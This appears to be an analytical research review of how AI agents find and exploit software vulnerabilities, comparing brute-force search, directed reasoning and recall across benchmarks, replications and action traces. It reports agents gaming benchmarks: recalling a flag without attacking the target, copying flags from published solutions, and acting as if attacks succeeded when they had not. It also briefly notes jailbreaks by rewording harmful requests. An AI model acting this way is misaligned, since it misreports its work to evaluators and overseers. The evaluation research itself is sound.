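AISI's curves look much like those for fuzzing, where Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of the number of machines added a roughly constant number of new vulnerabilities. An agent that never guesses can produce the same curve, so the resemblance doesn't show that agents search as blindly as fuzzers do.

In a hypothetical example, a guesser and a methodical agent each solve the same five tasks. The guesser needs an average of 10 tries for the easiest task and 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 for the others. The methodical agent solves each task by a fixed procedure, which always takes as many actions as the guesser's average number of tries.

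| Tries or actions allowed per task | Tasks the guesser solves, on average | Tasks the methodical agent solves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 4 |

Each tenfold increase in budget lets both of them solve about one more task. The curve shows that the tasks vary widely in how much effort they take, but it doesn't show what that effort consists of.

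In repeated guessing, each task has some probability p of being solved on a single attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that, for large k, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−b) if the density of tasks with p close to zero follows p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. When b is small, many tasks are very hard and the unsolved share falls slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* reaches the same result by a similar derivation.

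An exception in the data helps confirm this. Researchers repeatedly varied the wording of harmful requests to get several models to answer them. The average failure rate fell as a power law for most models but faster for Llama 3 8B, because every request to it eventually worked and none was hard enough to slow the decline.

AISI's explanation is closer to a methodical agent than to blind search. It thinks each larger token budget brings another group of longer tasks within reach. It also points out that tasks that take humans longer tend to take the agent more tokens, even counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. But luck could produce that pattern too. If blind search takes 100 million tokens on average for one task and a billion for another, the luckiest of 50 runs will take about 2 million tokens on the first and 20 million on the second.

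The differences between models are more informative than the shape of any one curve. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones do, especially on harder tasks. This suggests that newer models don't only get more done with each token, but also search in a better way or can take steps that older models can't. If a new model searched just as the old one did but got ten times as much done with each token, it would achieve with 1 million tokens what the old model achieved with 10 million, and on a logarithmic curve each further doubling would bring both models the same gain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an older model's curve may just be starting to rise. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so progress is less uniform than it appears from the averages.

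### One long run or several fresh starts

Someone with 100 million tokens can use them on one long run or on several independent ones. If an agent learns from its earlier work, continuing should work better than starting again. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) tested this on 14 programming and research problems, none of which involved hacking. It measured progress in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

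Independent attempts provide a reference that is the same for every problem. Suppose one searcher makes n attempts, another makes m, and each submits its best result. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first searcher wins with probability n / (n + m). That makes the odds n to m, which corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n / m).

A searcher who keeps starting afresh therefore gains exactly 400 points from each tenfold increase in budget.

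Several of the four agents gained faster than this at first, so they were benefiting from their own earlier work. By 100 million tokens, all four were gaining more slowly, and a new run would have been a better use of their next tokens. The strongest human contestants kept learning about a problem for days and eventually overtook the agents tested against them. On a packing puzzle, three parallel runs beat one long run with the same total budget by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of the time. They beat ten short runs by 355 points, which corresponds to about 89%.

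AISI and Irregular found a similar trade-off in hacking. As they raised the limit on each run, the cost per success first fell, because very short runs seldom succeed, and then rose, because long runs continue even when the model has made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. Extending a run is therefore worthwhile only up to a point, after which an attacker does better to start new runs and rely on the variation between them.

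Fresh starts have a drawback too, since they throw away any progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of using a budget and found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where an agent's actions have lasting effects on its environment. Hacking tasks are like this, although the study's hacking data came from earlier tests outside the controlled comparison.

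### Small models and the FreeBSD flaw

Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, challenged the importance of the model in a different way. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested much cheaper models on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Starting with the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, he isolated the faulty function, added some context about where its data came from, and asked eight models to look for security problems.

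All eight models found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, where they had to account for numbers wrapping around. One small open model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain and another worked out most of it, but Qwen3 32B classed the code as robust. GPT-OSS-120b also failed a simple exercise that an even smaller model passed.

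Fort calls this a "jagged frontier", meaning that no model is best at everything and larger models aren't reliably better. He concludes that the advantage comes from the surrounding system, which selects code for the model to analyze and checks the model's findings. AISLE builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Fort published the transcripts and described the test's limits.

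The main limitation of Fort's test is that he had already done much of the searching. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the test to asking someone to find a typo in a particular paragraph on page 306, whereas Mythos Preview had to proofread the whole 1,000-page book. Fort concedes that his results are an upper limit on how well the models would do in a fully independent search, and that some prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound.

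Another objection concerns false alarms. After a reader pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD function, Fort tested several models on both versions, running six of them three times on each. Those six found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but recognized the corrected code as safe in only 6 of 18. Three models called it unsafe every time.

A model that gives the same answer for faulty and corrected code hasn't shown that it can tell them apart. If a program has 10,000 functions, 5 of them flawed, and a model flags every flawed function and half of the safe ones, only about one in 1,000 flagged functions is actually flawed. The corrected function was a hard test because it closely resembles the flawed one, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be lower. But even a low rate can produce many false alarms when there is so much safe code.

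Fort's test shows that recognizing some flaws takes less ability than their age and fame suggest. It doesn't show that blind search would have found them, because the models received the information that a search has to provide.

### Tests without hints

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed most of that help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models either the whole file or just the faulty function and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. It ran each combination eight times. For three frontier models, the table shows the number of runs in which the model named the real flaw as its main finding. For OpenBSD, the model also had to identify at least one of the flaw's three parts.

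| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Narrowing the search from a whole file to a single function raised the three models' combined successes from 2 of 48 runs to 40 of 48, even though a file is already a tiny part of an operating system. Opus 4.6 did name the right FreeBSD function in seven of the whole-file runs, but only after first blaming something else.

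Most of the OpenBSD successes were also incomplete. Across all five models and 40 runs on the isolated function, only four responses included the wraparound step, and one of those still concluded that the code was safe. The models could identify the missing check without explaining why it mattered. Working out why it mattered looks much more like reasoning than like recognizing a familiar mistake, and extra coverage wouldn't supply that reasoning.

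Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used a better harness. The model first divided a file into chunks, and then a separate agent examined each chunk and could open other files to check its ideas. Vidoc chose the files but left the division to the model. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had three runs at each of five cases:

| Program | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
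| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL | partial | partial |

Botan and wolfSSL are libraries for encrypted communication, and their flaws involve how they check digital certificates. In wolfSSL, the models flagged a missing check in the right place but misidentified the rule it should have enforced. Scanning a file never cost more than $30.

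The OpenBSD results suggest that both the harness and the model matter. Opus 4.6 failed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and succeeded in all three of Vidoc's. If the two setups were equally good, there would be less than a 1% chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc's runs. But the companies judged success differently, and Vidoc's standard for "exact" may have been looser than Semgrep's three-part test. In Vidoc's harness, GPT-5.4 failed in all three of its runs. With so few runs, the difference between the models could be chance, but it fits Fort's own finding that models differ sharply on this flaw.

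### Scanning everything with a cheap model

In *System Over Model*, Fort responds to the objection about isolated code by scanning whole projects. The scanner, nano-analyzer, is a deliberately simple program that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times to weed out mistakes. It can't run code or decide what to look at next. Fort calls the approach "brute-force coverage".

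He first tried it on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Three open models were in both this test and the earlier one. Their correct verdicts on the corrected code rose from 5 in 9 runs to 8 in 9, but their detection of the real flaw fell from 9 in 9 to 6 in 9. The reviewing stage probably explains much of the improvement on the corrected code, and having to read a whole file may explain some of the missed detections. The test counted only false alarms about this flaw, so the true number of false alarms could be higher.

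Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scan took ten hours. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs together cost less than $100 in model fees. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. With help from coding assistants, Fort examined the 30 to 40 rated most likely to be real, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years.

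Fort's result is some of the best evidence that success comes from more attempts. Fort didn't need to rank files as Carlini's team had, because reading every file guarantees that one run covers the file with the flaw. Even if a cheap model has only a modest chance of recognizing the flaw on each pass, more passes can make up for that at little cost.

More attempts can't make up for a q of zero. Fort expects nano-analyzer to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found, as well as many complex logic flaws. The tool's instructions also describe common memory errors, so it searches with some knowledge even when it covers files blindly. The $100 doesn't include the work of reviewing the findings. A benchmark would have counted a real flaw ranked 200th on the list as a detection, even though nobody would have read that finding.

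AISLE has since claimed that expensive models can't match the thoroughness of well-designed security systems. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort supports this by counting three publicly recorded FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. That is a respectable result for AISLE, but it doesn't show how hard the flaws were to find or how much either company spent looking.

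### What it means to credit the harness

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) later measured the effect of the harness more directly. It covers flaws that let one user reach another's data by changing an identifier in a request, with 144 confirmed examples across four programs. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many of these flaws with the best of three harnesses as with the worst.

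Semgrep concludes that the harness matters more than the model, though the margin is slim. Without special harnesses, the best model found 38.2% of the flaws, 5.7 times the worst model's 6.7%. One of the three harnesses is also Semgrep's own product. A Mythos model found only 13.9%, but this is weak evidence of the model's own ability, because Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's security tool, which looks for many other kinds of flaw.

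Firefox offers a rough real-world comparison of the effects of the harness and the model. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* estimates that Mozilla fixed about 25 security bugs a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it had a new harness and Opus 4.6. In April, with Mythos Preview in the harness, its fixes included about 234 bugs credited to that model. The essay infers that the harness and the model each had a large, separate effect. That seems likely, but the first increase came from a harness and a model together, and the amount of scanning may also have changed.

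A harness can add volume by sending every file to a model, but it can also add direction, so crediting the harness isn't the same as crediting brute force. Semgrep got better results when ordinary software first picked out suspicious places for the model to examine. AISLE's system contains advice from security experts about where mistakes tend to occur. In both cases, people have put some of the intelligence into the software around the model, and the search as a whole may be more directed than the model could manage alone.

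This also helps explain the disagreement. Anthropic is right that its model chose which files to examine, and AISLE is right that its harness did the equivalent job, but both searches depend on someone or something having narrowed the possibilities. Only nano-analyzer largely does without that narrowing, and as a result it produces hundreds of findings that a person or a stronger model must sort.

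### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The small-model dispute is mainly about finding flaws. Epoch AI warns against confusing this with exploiting them, and it found a clear jump in exploitation ability with Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks behind that estimate count a single attempt per task, and the others allow a fixed number, such as 8 or 16, so extra attempts don't explain why one model beats another on the same test. However, the testers didn't always use the same harness or number of tokens, so better models may not be the only reason for the higher scores.

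In June, the best models were already scoring near the maximum on every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it had to rely on counts of reported vulnerabilities, which are more ambiguous. Models still have plenty of room to improve on Semgrep's August benchmark, but it covers only one kind of flaw.

More attempts should help more with finding flaws than with building exploits, because a search can easily be split by file, and a run that misses a flaw doesn't stop another from finding it. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of Epoch AI's analysis, predicts that such searches will move from "sparse sampling" to "dense sampling", in which agents examine nearly all the code instead of a small part of it. Building an exploit is harder to divide, because each stage depends on what the earlier ones made possible.

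The replications fit this distinction. Vidoc didn't attempt the full FreeBSD exploit. Fort asked the small models how they would overcome its main difficulty, that the attack needed more space than the flaw provided. They understood the problem and suggested several ways around it, but none proposed Mythos Preview's solution of delivering the attack in many small pieces. Fort thinks that kind of creative step is what most distinguishes the strongest models. He expects the gap to narrow if small models can run code and test their ideas, but he gave them no tools and didn't check whether any of their suggestions would work.

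## What action logs show about how agents search

Tests that vary the budget or the model show how often agents succeed, but not how they search. Researchers can study that by reading a run's trace, which records each action, its output and any reasoning the model wrote. Most of the Hugging Face traces are unpublished, but researchers who run their own benchmarks can read theirs in full.

### What a trace can and cannot reveal

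Action logs reliably show what an agent did and in what order. A reader can count how often it repeated a command, check whether it used a password it had found, and see whether a flag appeared before or after an attack. The agent's reasons are harder to establish. For example, an agent might read an error page and then try an attack that suits the software behind it. The log would look the same whether the agent recognized the software from the page or tries that attack first on every website.

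Some agents strongly favor certain kinds of attack. In CyBiasBench, a study of 630 sessions cited in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), each of five agents kept to a narrow subset of the ten attack families, however the testers prompted it.

The reasoning that a model writes down may not describe what caused its choices. It can justify a move the model would have made anyway, or leave out a remembered solution that suggested the move. Stated reasoning is more convincing when it rules out some actions and the agent then avoids them, as when an agent writes that a password should work on only one of three machines and then tries only that machine.

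Researchers who analyse traces therefore try not to rely much on the model's own account of what it is doing. Milner and colleagues use judge models that label each step from the action and its output alone. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reverse-engineer compiled programs to recover a flag. An agent that plans to write a script to compute the flag gets no credit until it has written the script. For steps that consist only of understanding, such as recognizing an algorithm, a judge model must quote evidence from the trace without knowing whether the run succeeded.

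A human expert who checked 15 of these runs agreed with the judge on 53 of 60 verdicts about understanding. Four of the seven disagreements came from one successful run, where the expert saw understanding at all four relevant stages and the judge saw it at none. It can be hard to tell whether an agent understood what it was doing, even from the whole trace.

Single actions are even less informative. Milner and colleagues tried to identify unearned flags from the command that first produced each one. Their detector raised an alarm for 29.0% of the flags without evidence of an attack and 28.2% of those that came from a real attack, so it was useless for telling them apart. Listing the readable text in a program, for instance, can be part of a careful analysis or can reveal a flag that someone left in plain view, and a reader can tell which only from the earlier steps.

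### Solved targets and dead ends

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) looked at how agents divide their effort among many targets. The agents faced 40 vulnerable web services on one machine and weren't told what the services were or what was wrong with them. After an initial scan, a first agent works on each service with a small budget. If it fails, a supervising model summarizes what the agent learned and writes a task for the next one. After three failures, another model can suggest a change of direction. The system abandons a service if repeated attempts turn up nothing of at least medium severity.

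One experiment with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 varied the budget per agent and the number of agents allowed for each service.

| Model | Budget per agent | Agent limit | Services solved | Agents per solved service | Agents per dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.15 | 10 | 25 of 40 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.30 | 7 | 22 of 40 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.00 | 4 | 24 of 40 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
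| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.15 | 10 | 10 of 40 | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.30 | 7 | 10 of 40 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.00 | 4 | 15 of 40 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

Solved services typically took one or two longer-running agents, while dead ends took a series of short-lived ones. Rani and colleagues conclude that success depends more on sustained reasoning than on extensive exploration.

Part of this contrast comes from the design. A new agent starts only when the earlier ones have failed, so dead ends necessarily get more agents. An agent can also get up to four budget extensions if a review of its work is promising, so sustained work may be a result of progress as well as a cause of it.

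The totals are more informative than the averages because they show how little the later agents added. In the first row of the table, GPT-5.2 used 152 agents. The first 40 solved at least 20 services, and the other 112 solved at most five. If agents had been guessing blindly, with the same chance of success on every service, the later ones would have done as well as the first. Opus 4.5 used 256 later agents at the same setting, and they solved at most seven services.

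These results count against the idea that repeated fresh attempts will eventually succeed by luck, at least within ten attempts. They don't show that the successful agents reasoned well, because the services differ in difficulty and the first agents may have solved the easy ones. Each agent also had room for plenty of trial and error, since GPT-5.2's agents averaged 35 to 49 rounds of interaction. The count of solved services calls for caution too, because GPT-5.2 submitted only seven correct flags for the 40 services in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why so many more count as solved here.

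The main results, which cover six models, are another reason to doubt that the amount of activity alone explains success. Qwen 3.5 used the most rounds, 346 on average, and submitted five correct flags, while Opus 4.5 used 40 and submitted seven. Gemini 3 Pro submitted the most correct flags, 11, but it used 315 rounds, so models that use many rounds can evidently do well or badly.

One run shows that short-lived agents can succeed in series when each builds on the last one's findings. The target was a web page that filtered certain words out of a visitor's text and then passed the text to the operating system. The first agent identified a possible flaw, the second confirmed it, and the next two worked out how the filter behaved. The fifth tried the well-known ways around the filter without success. The supervising models then passed on a list of less common ideas, and the sixth agent used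 one of them to get the flag. The run took 36 rounds and cost about $4. Although the fifth agent was more or less working through a list, the earlier agents' findings had established which one was worth trying.

### Repetition, understanding and the length of a run

Failed runs often look long and repetitive, but their length partly reflects the difficulty of the tasks and doesn't show that persistence is useless. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which analyses coding agents, cites a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 software engineering runs. Longer runs failed more often overall, but less often once the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

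An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose short runs succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while long runs succeed on 90% and 20%. If nine-tenths of the short runs are on easy tasks and nine-tenths of the long runs are on hard ones, short runs succeed 73% of the time overall and long runs 27%. Long runs look much worse even though they do better on both kinds of task. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that gathering context and checking work distinguished successful runs from failed ones. These behaviors are better signs of directed search than run length is.

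Benkraouda and colleagues found a similar difference in hacking tasks. They tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models, the newest being Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and compared successful and failed runs on 61 of the harder reverse-engineering tasks. Successful runs more often moved from analysing the program to writing a script that solved it, while failed runs repeated commands and analysed the whole program again. In random pairs of one successful and one failed run, the failed run was more repetitive about 68% to 74% of the time, ignoring ties.

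Successful and failed runs began to differ when the agent had to understand the program's central algorithm. Agents were equally likely to understand the program's overall flow in both, but they recognized the algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. They worked out the exact conditions that a correct input must meet in 49% of successful runs and 19% of failed ones. This favours directed search, but about half the successful runs contain no clear statement of those conditions. The agents may have understood them without writing them down, or the judge may have missed the evidence, as it did in most of its disagreements with the human expert. Some agents may also have found a shortcut.

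Larger budgets and instructions to persist turned few failures into successes. Benkraouda and colleagues raised the budget to $5 for 28 runs in which Opus 4.7 had used up its original $3, and 14% of them then succeeded. OpenAI's coding model Codex usually failed by giving up, and telling it to persist turned 10% to 15% of those failures into successes. These figures may overstate the benefit of both changes, because a second attempt with the original settings might also have solved some of the tasks.

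### Where agents search badly

Traces also show a lot of poor searching. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. Agents could handle individual stages of an attack, but between stages they lost track of credentials, open sessions and routes through the network. They also took plausible output as proof that an action had worked. According to the reviewers, most failures to move through a network happened because the agent's picture of it was out of date.

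A search with such failures can still be directed, but it is done badly. An agent that tries an expired password because it believes the password still works is acting on a model of the target that it has failed to update. Its login attempts could look exactly like guessing to the defender watching them.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, read 200 failed runs from five systems to measure how common such mistakes were. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool incorrectly, often after describing the right attack. The other 58% were failures of planning or memory, including forgetting earlier findings such as credentials (18%), committing too early to one approach (16%), and poorly balancing exploring and attacking (12%). Planning and memory failures made up most of the failures on attacks of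 five to ten steps, while missing tools and knowledge were the main problem on tasks of one to three steps.

Better models reduced these failures in that study but didn't eliminate them. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the five systems' success rates on short web tasks from 27–39% to 40–49%. On a network of five machines, the best result rose from one machine to two. *PentestEval* (2025), the source of one of the review's main figures, tested nine models and found that complete attacks succeeded 31% of the time. All these models are well behind the current ones. Mythos Preview's success on AISI's company network suggests that newer models are much better at keeping track of a long intrusion.

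The harness matters here too. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes PentestGPT, a 2024 system that kept a written tree of what it had tried and discovered but still lost context in long sessions. Deng and colleagues built a successor that also estimates how difficult each line of attack is and drops those that look unpromising. The successor took over four of the five machines. In another test that Markovic describes, a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best alternative did so in three. A gap that large suggests that many of the failures came from how people had set up the agents.

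*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often agents repeated a single step. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale on a small Windows network, with an expert's plan, the agent's own plan, or no help. Even successful runs contained many retries. One setup step took four attempts, and another took nine attempts and 53,000 tokens. An agent working without help tried 15 times to obtain a password, using about 260,000 tokens, and failed.

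Some of these retries were well directed, because each error gave the agent a reason to try something different. In the step that took four attempts, the first attempts failed because of syntax errors and the next because of a permission problem. The agent then changed its method and succeeded. In other runs, the attempts differed only superficially and kept failing in the same way. That is worse than an orderly blind search, which would at least avoid trying the same thing twice.

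Agents sometimes acted as if they had succeeded when they hadn't. One Sonnet 4.5 run failed to find a new password, tried an old one on another machine, and ended when that failed. An Opus 4.5 run also failed to get the credentials it was looking for, but found another way to reach the protected file. With the expert's plan, both Claude models and GPT-5.1 completed all nine steps of the simpler attack. Their results were much more erratic when they had to plan for themselves. However, the published results cover only the best run in each condition, and the study didn't include newer models.

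A test outside hacking looked more directly at whether models use feedback to decide what to try next. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models puzzles with a hidden rule, such as a cipher or an electronic circuit. The model could submit ten inputs and see the outputs, and then had to predict the outputs for new inputs. In one version, it saw each output before choosing the next input. In the other, it saw no outputs until it had chosen all ten inputs.

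Immediate feedback should have helped a lot. For example, someone might have to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000 by asking whether it is greater than other numbers. They need at most ten questions if they can choose each one after hearing the last answer, but 999 to be sure of finding it if they must write all the questions in advance.

The three models in this comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini, did about equally well in both versions. On one circuit, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time, in order, whether or not it could see the results, and then got every prediction wrong. The models still had to infer the rule from the outputs, but the outputs had little effect on what they tried next. All three date from 2025. Among the 19 models in the wider study, the newer ones generally did better, but none of the 19 was from 2026.

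The puzzles were less familiar to the models than hacking is. Training data probably included thousands of permission errors, so an agent that encounters one may be able to choose its next step without devising a strategy. If so, agents might adapt well to familiar errors but poorly to a target that behaves in a new way.

### Recall as a third explanation

An agent that already knows the answer doesn't need to try many things or reason about the target. Milner and colleagues looked for such prior knowledge in 1,435 attempts at 240 capture-the-flag challenges by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For each recovered flag, they found where it first appeared in the trace and whether the agent had attacked the target before that. Human experts reviewed the 127 cases in which a flag first appeared in the model's reasoning.

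| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share of 1,056 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the target | about 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning, without a visible attack | 115 | 10.9% |
| Flag exposed without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program that would reveal the flag, but it couldn't reach the server. It searched its own machine and found only empty files. It then wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In another case, Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag. A scoring system that checks only the flag would count both as successful hacks.

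Outright recall was rare, with nine flags from training and eight from outside sources. Flags left in plain view were a much bigger problem for these benchmarks. But the method traces only the source of the flag, not the source of the idea for the attack, so an agent that remembers a published solution and carries out its steps on the target counts as having earned the flag. The 1.6% is therefore a lower bound on how much of the agents' success recall explains.

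Milner and colleagues cite other research suggesting that the full effect may be larger. In a study called CTFusion, agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in an established collection but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, so recall may not explain the whole gap. Giving an agent web search raised its score from about 13% to 24%, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

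Benkraouda and colleagues tested directly whether models had memorised flags by giving them only a challenge's description, without the program they would need to analyse, and asking for the flag. Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for two of 27 challenges (7.4%) from picoCTF, a popular competition for students, and it could hardly have guessed them. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each matched at least four consecutive characters in about a quarter of the challenges, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation because flags often contain words related to the task. On the harder NYU-CTF collection, no model produced a complete flag, and partial matches were rare.

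The researchers also renamed challenges that the models had solved, or reworded the descriptions, while leaving the programs the same. On picoCTF, success rates fell by at most five percentage points. On NYU-CTF, renaming lowered Opus 4.7's success rate by about 8 points, Codex's by 19 and GPT-5's by 30. Oddly, the drop was largest where the models had memorized the fewest flags. A familiar name might still help a model recall a method, even if the model hasn't memorized the flag.

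Chance could also explain the drops. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers retested only the challenges that a model had already solved. If a model solves a hard challenge 80% of the time, it will fail about one retest in five even if nobody changes the name. This would affect the harder collection more, which is where the larger drops occurred. The models still solved most of the retested challenges after the changes, so the names and descriptions can't fully explain their success.

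### Why scores alone cannot settle it

The final score does not reflect most of these differences. In the study by Milner and colleagues, six models recovered the flags for two challenges without carrying out the intended attack on either. One challenge exposed its flag, so the models had nothing to work out. On the other, all six derived the flag by reasoning about the program. A benchmark gives both results the same credit, although only the second is evidence of analysis.

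Giving credit only for flags that followed a visible attack lowered each model's score by 17% to 23%. It also changed the ranking, though models with similar scores can easily change places. This stricter score would unfairly penalize models that reasoned their way to a flag without a visible attack, and it still wouldn't distinguish a well-chosen attack from one that worked only after many failed guesses.

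Failures can be just as ambiguous. In the tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, Codex completed the largest share of the stages towards a solution but solved the fewest challenges, at 44.7%. Opus 4.7 solved the most, at 62.4%. This is partly because an agent can skip stages and still find the flag. On the easy picoCTF challenges, agents showed more understanding of the program in failed runs than in successful ones, recognizing its central algorithm in 95% of failed runs compared with 77% of successful ones.

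## Tests that would separate the two explanations

Most tests give the agent a familiar target, plenty of tries and immediate feedback. Almost any kind of search does well under those conditions, which is partly why scores and traces are hard to interpret. Researchers can learn more by changing one condition at a time, choosing changes that should hurt one kind of search more than another. The table shows what to expect if brute force, directed search or recall were the whole explanation.

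| Change | Brute-force search | Directed search | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | Success keeps rising, and weak models catch up | Success rises for a while, and weak models stay behind | Little change |
| Longer attack chain | Each extra step costs many tries | Each extra step costs a few tries | Little change if the agent remembers the whole solution |
| Less feedback | Success collapses | Success falls, but less where the agent can predict the result | Little change |
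| Unfamiliar target | Little change if the options are as numerous | Success falls, then partly recovers as the agent learns | Success collapses |
| Cap on attempts | Success falls roughly in line with the cap | Little change until the cap is very tight | Little change |

Real agents mix all three, so most results should fall between the columns. Varying the budget is the least useful test, because an agent that guesses and one that works methodically can produce the same curve.

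Controls like these are rare. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* reports that 36% of the studies it surveys compare their system with tools that don't use AI, 12% compare it with people, and 26% remove parts of the system to see what each contributes. In a review that Milner and colleagues cite, Happe and Cito found that most studies of hacking prototypes report little beyond success counts, and they called for baselines.

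### A blind baseline

The most direct test is to give the agent's tools, targets and budget to a program that chooses its actions at random. If the program does as well as the agent, the agent's choices added nothing. If it fails where the agent succeeds, the number of attempts alone can't explain the agent's success.

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running this test. The study used NetSecGame, a simulated company network in which the attacker starts on a random office machine and must find data on a server and send it out of the network. Each attacker could take up to 100 actions per game, such as scanning a network or exploiting a service.

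| Attacker | Games won | Average actions in a win |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.0% | not reported |
| Handwritten rules plus practice | 65.5% | 49.9 |
| Language model (gpt-oss-120b) | 95.1% | 27.8 |

Every attacker had the same limit, so the language model can't have won by making more tries. The random attacker was weak in one respect, because it had no memory and could repeat useless actions. On a step with 20 options, it would need 20 tries on average, while a blind search that never repeated an action would need 10.5. But it was helped by choosing only among actions that were valid at the time. Ondřej and colleagues assume there were 10 to 100 of these at each point, out of 1,034 in the whole game.

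The rule-based attacker used no language model. Its rules removed pointless actions, and it learned the rest from 331,000 practice games. It still closed two-thirds of the gap between random choice and the language model. Beating a random baseline therefore shows that a model knows something useful about networks, but not that it reasons about the particular network it is attacking.

A scanner is a tougher baseline. *PentestEval* includes one called Nuclei, which checks targets against prewritten templates, and also tests whether published severity scores are enough to decide which flaw to attack first. Experts write Nuclei's templates, so the scanner already contains some of the knowledge that makes a search directed, and an agent that only ties with it may still have searched well.

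Direction can also come from the harness. In *APT-Agent* (2026), an agent completed 59 of 70 attacks with two extra modules and 38 without them. One module repaired failed exploit attempts, including some that called for attack tools that didn't exist. The other removed redundant actions, and on one target cut the average number of rounds in the data-theft stage from 52 to 3. Someone who saw only the number of rounds might credit the model with judgement that came from the harness, so a fair random baseline needs the same harness as the agent.

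### The effective branching factor

Researchers can calculate an agent's effective branching factor from the number of actions it takes. Suppose an attack has m steps, each with B equally likely options, only one of which works. The attacker learns after every try whether it worked and never repeats an option. Blind search then takes (B + 1)/2 tries per step, so its average total is

A = m × (B + 1)/2.

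An agent that averages A actions therefore has an effective branching factor of

B = 2A/m − 1.

In a hypothetical chain of 6 steps with 20 options at each, blind search would average 6 × 10.5 = 63 actions. An agent that averages 9 actions, or 1.5 per step, has an effective branching factor of 2, because blind search would match it only if each step had 2 options.

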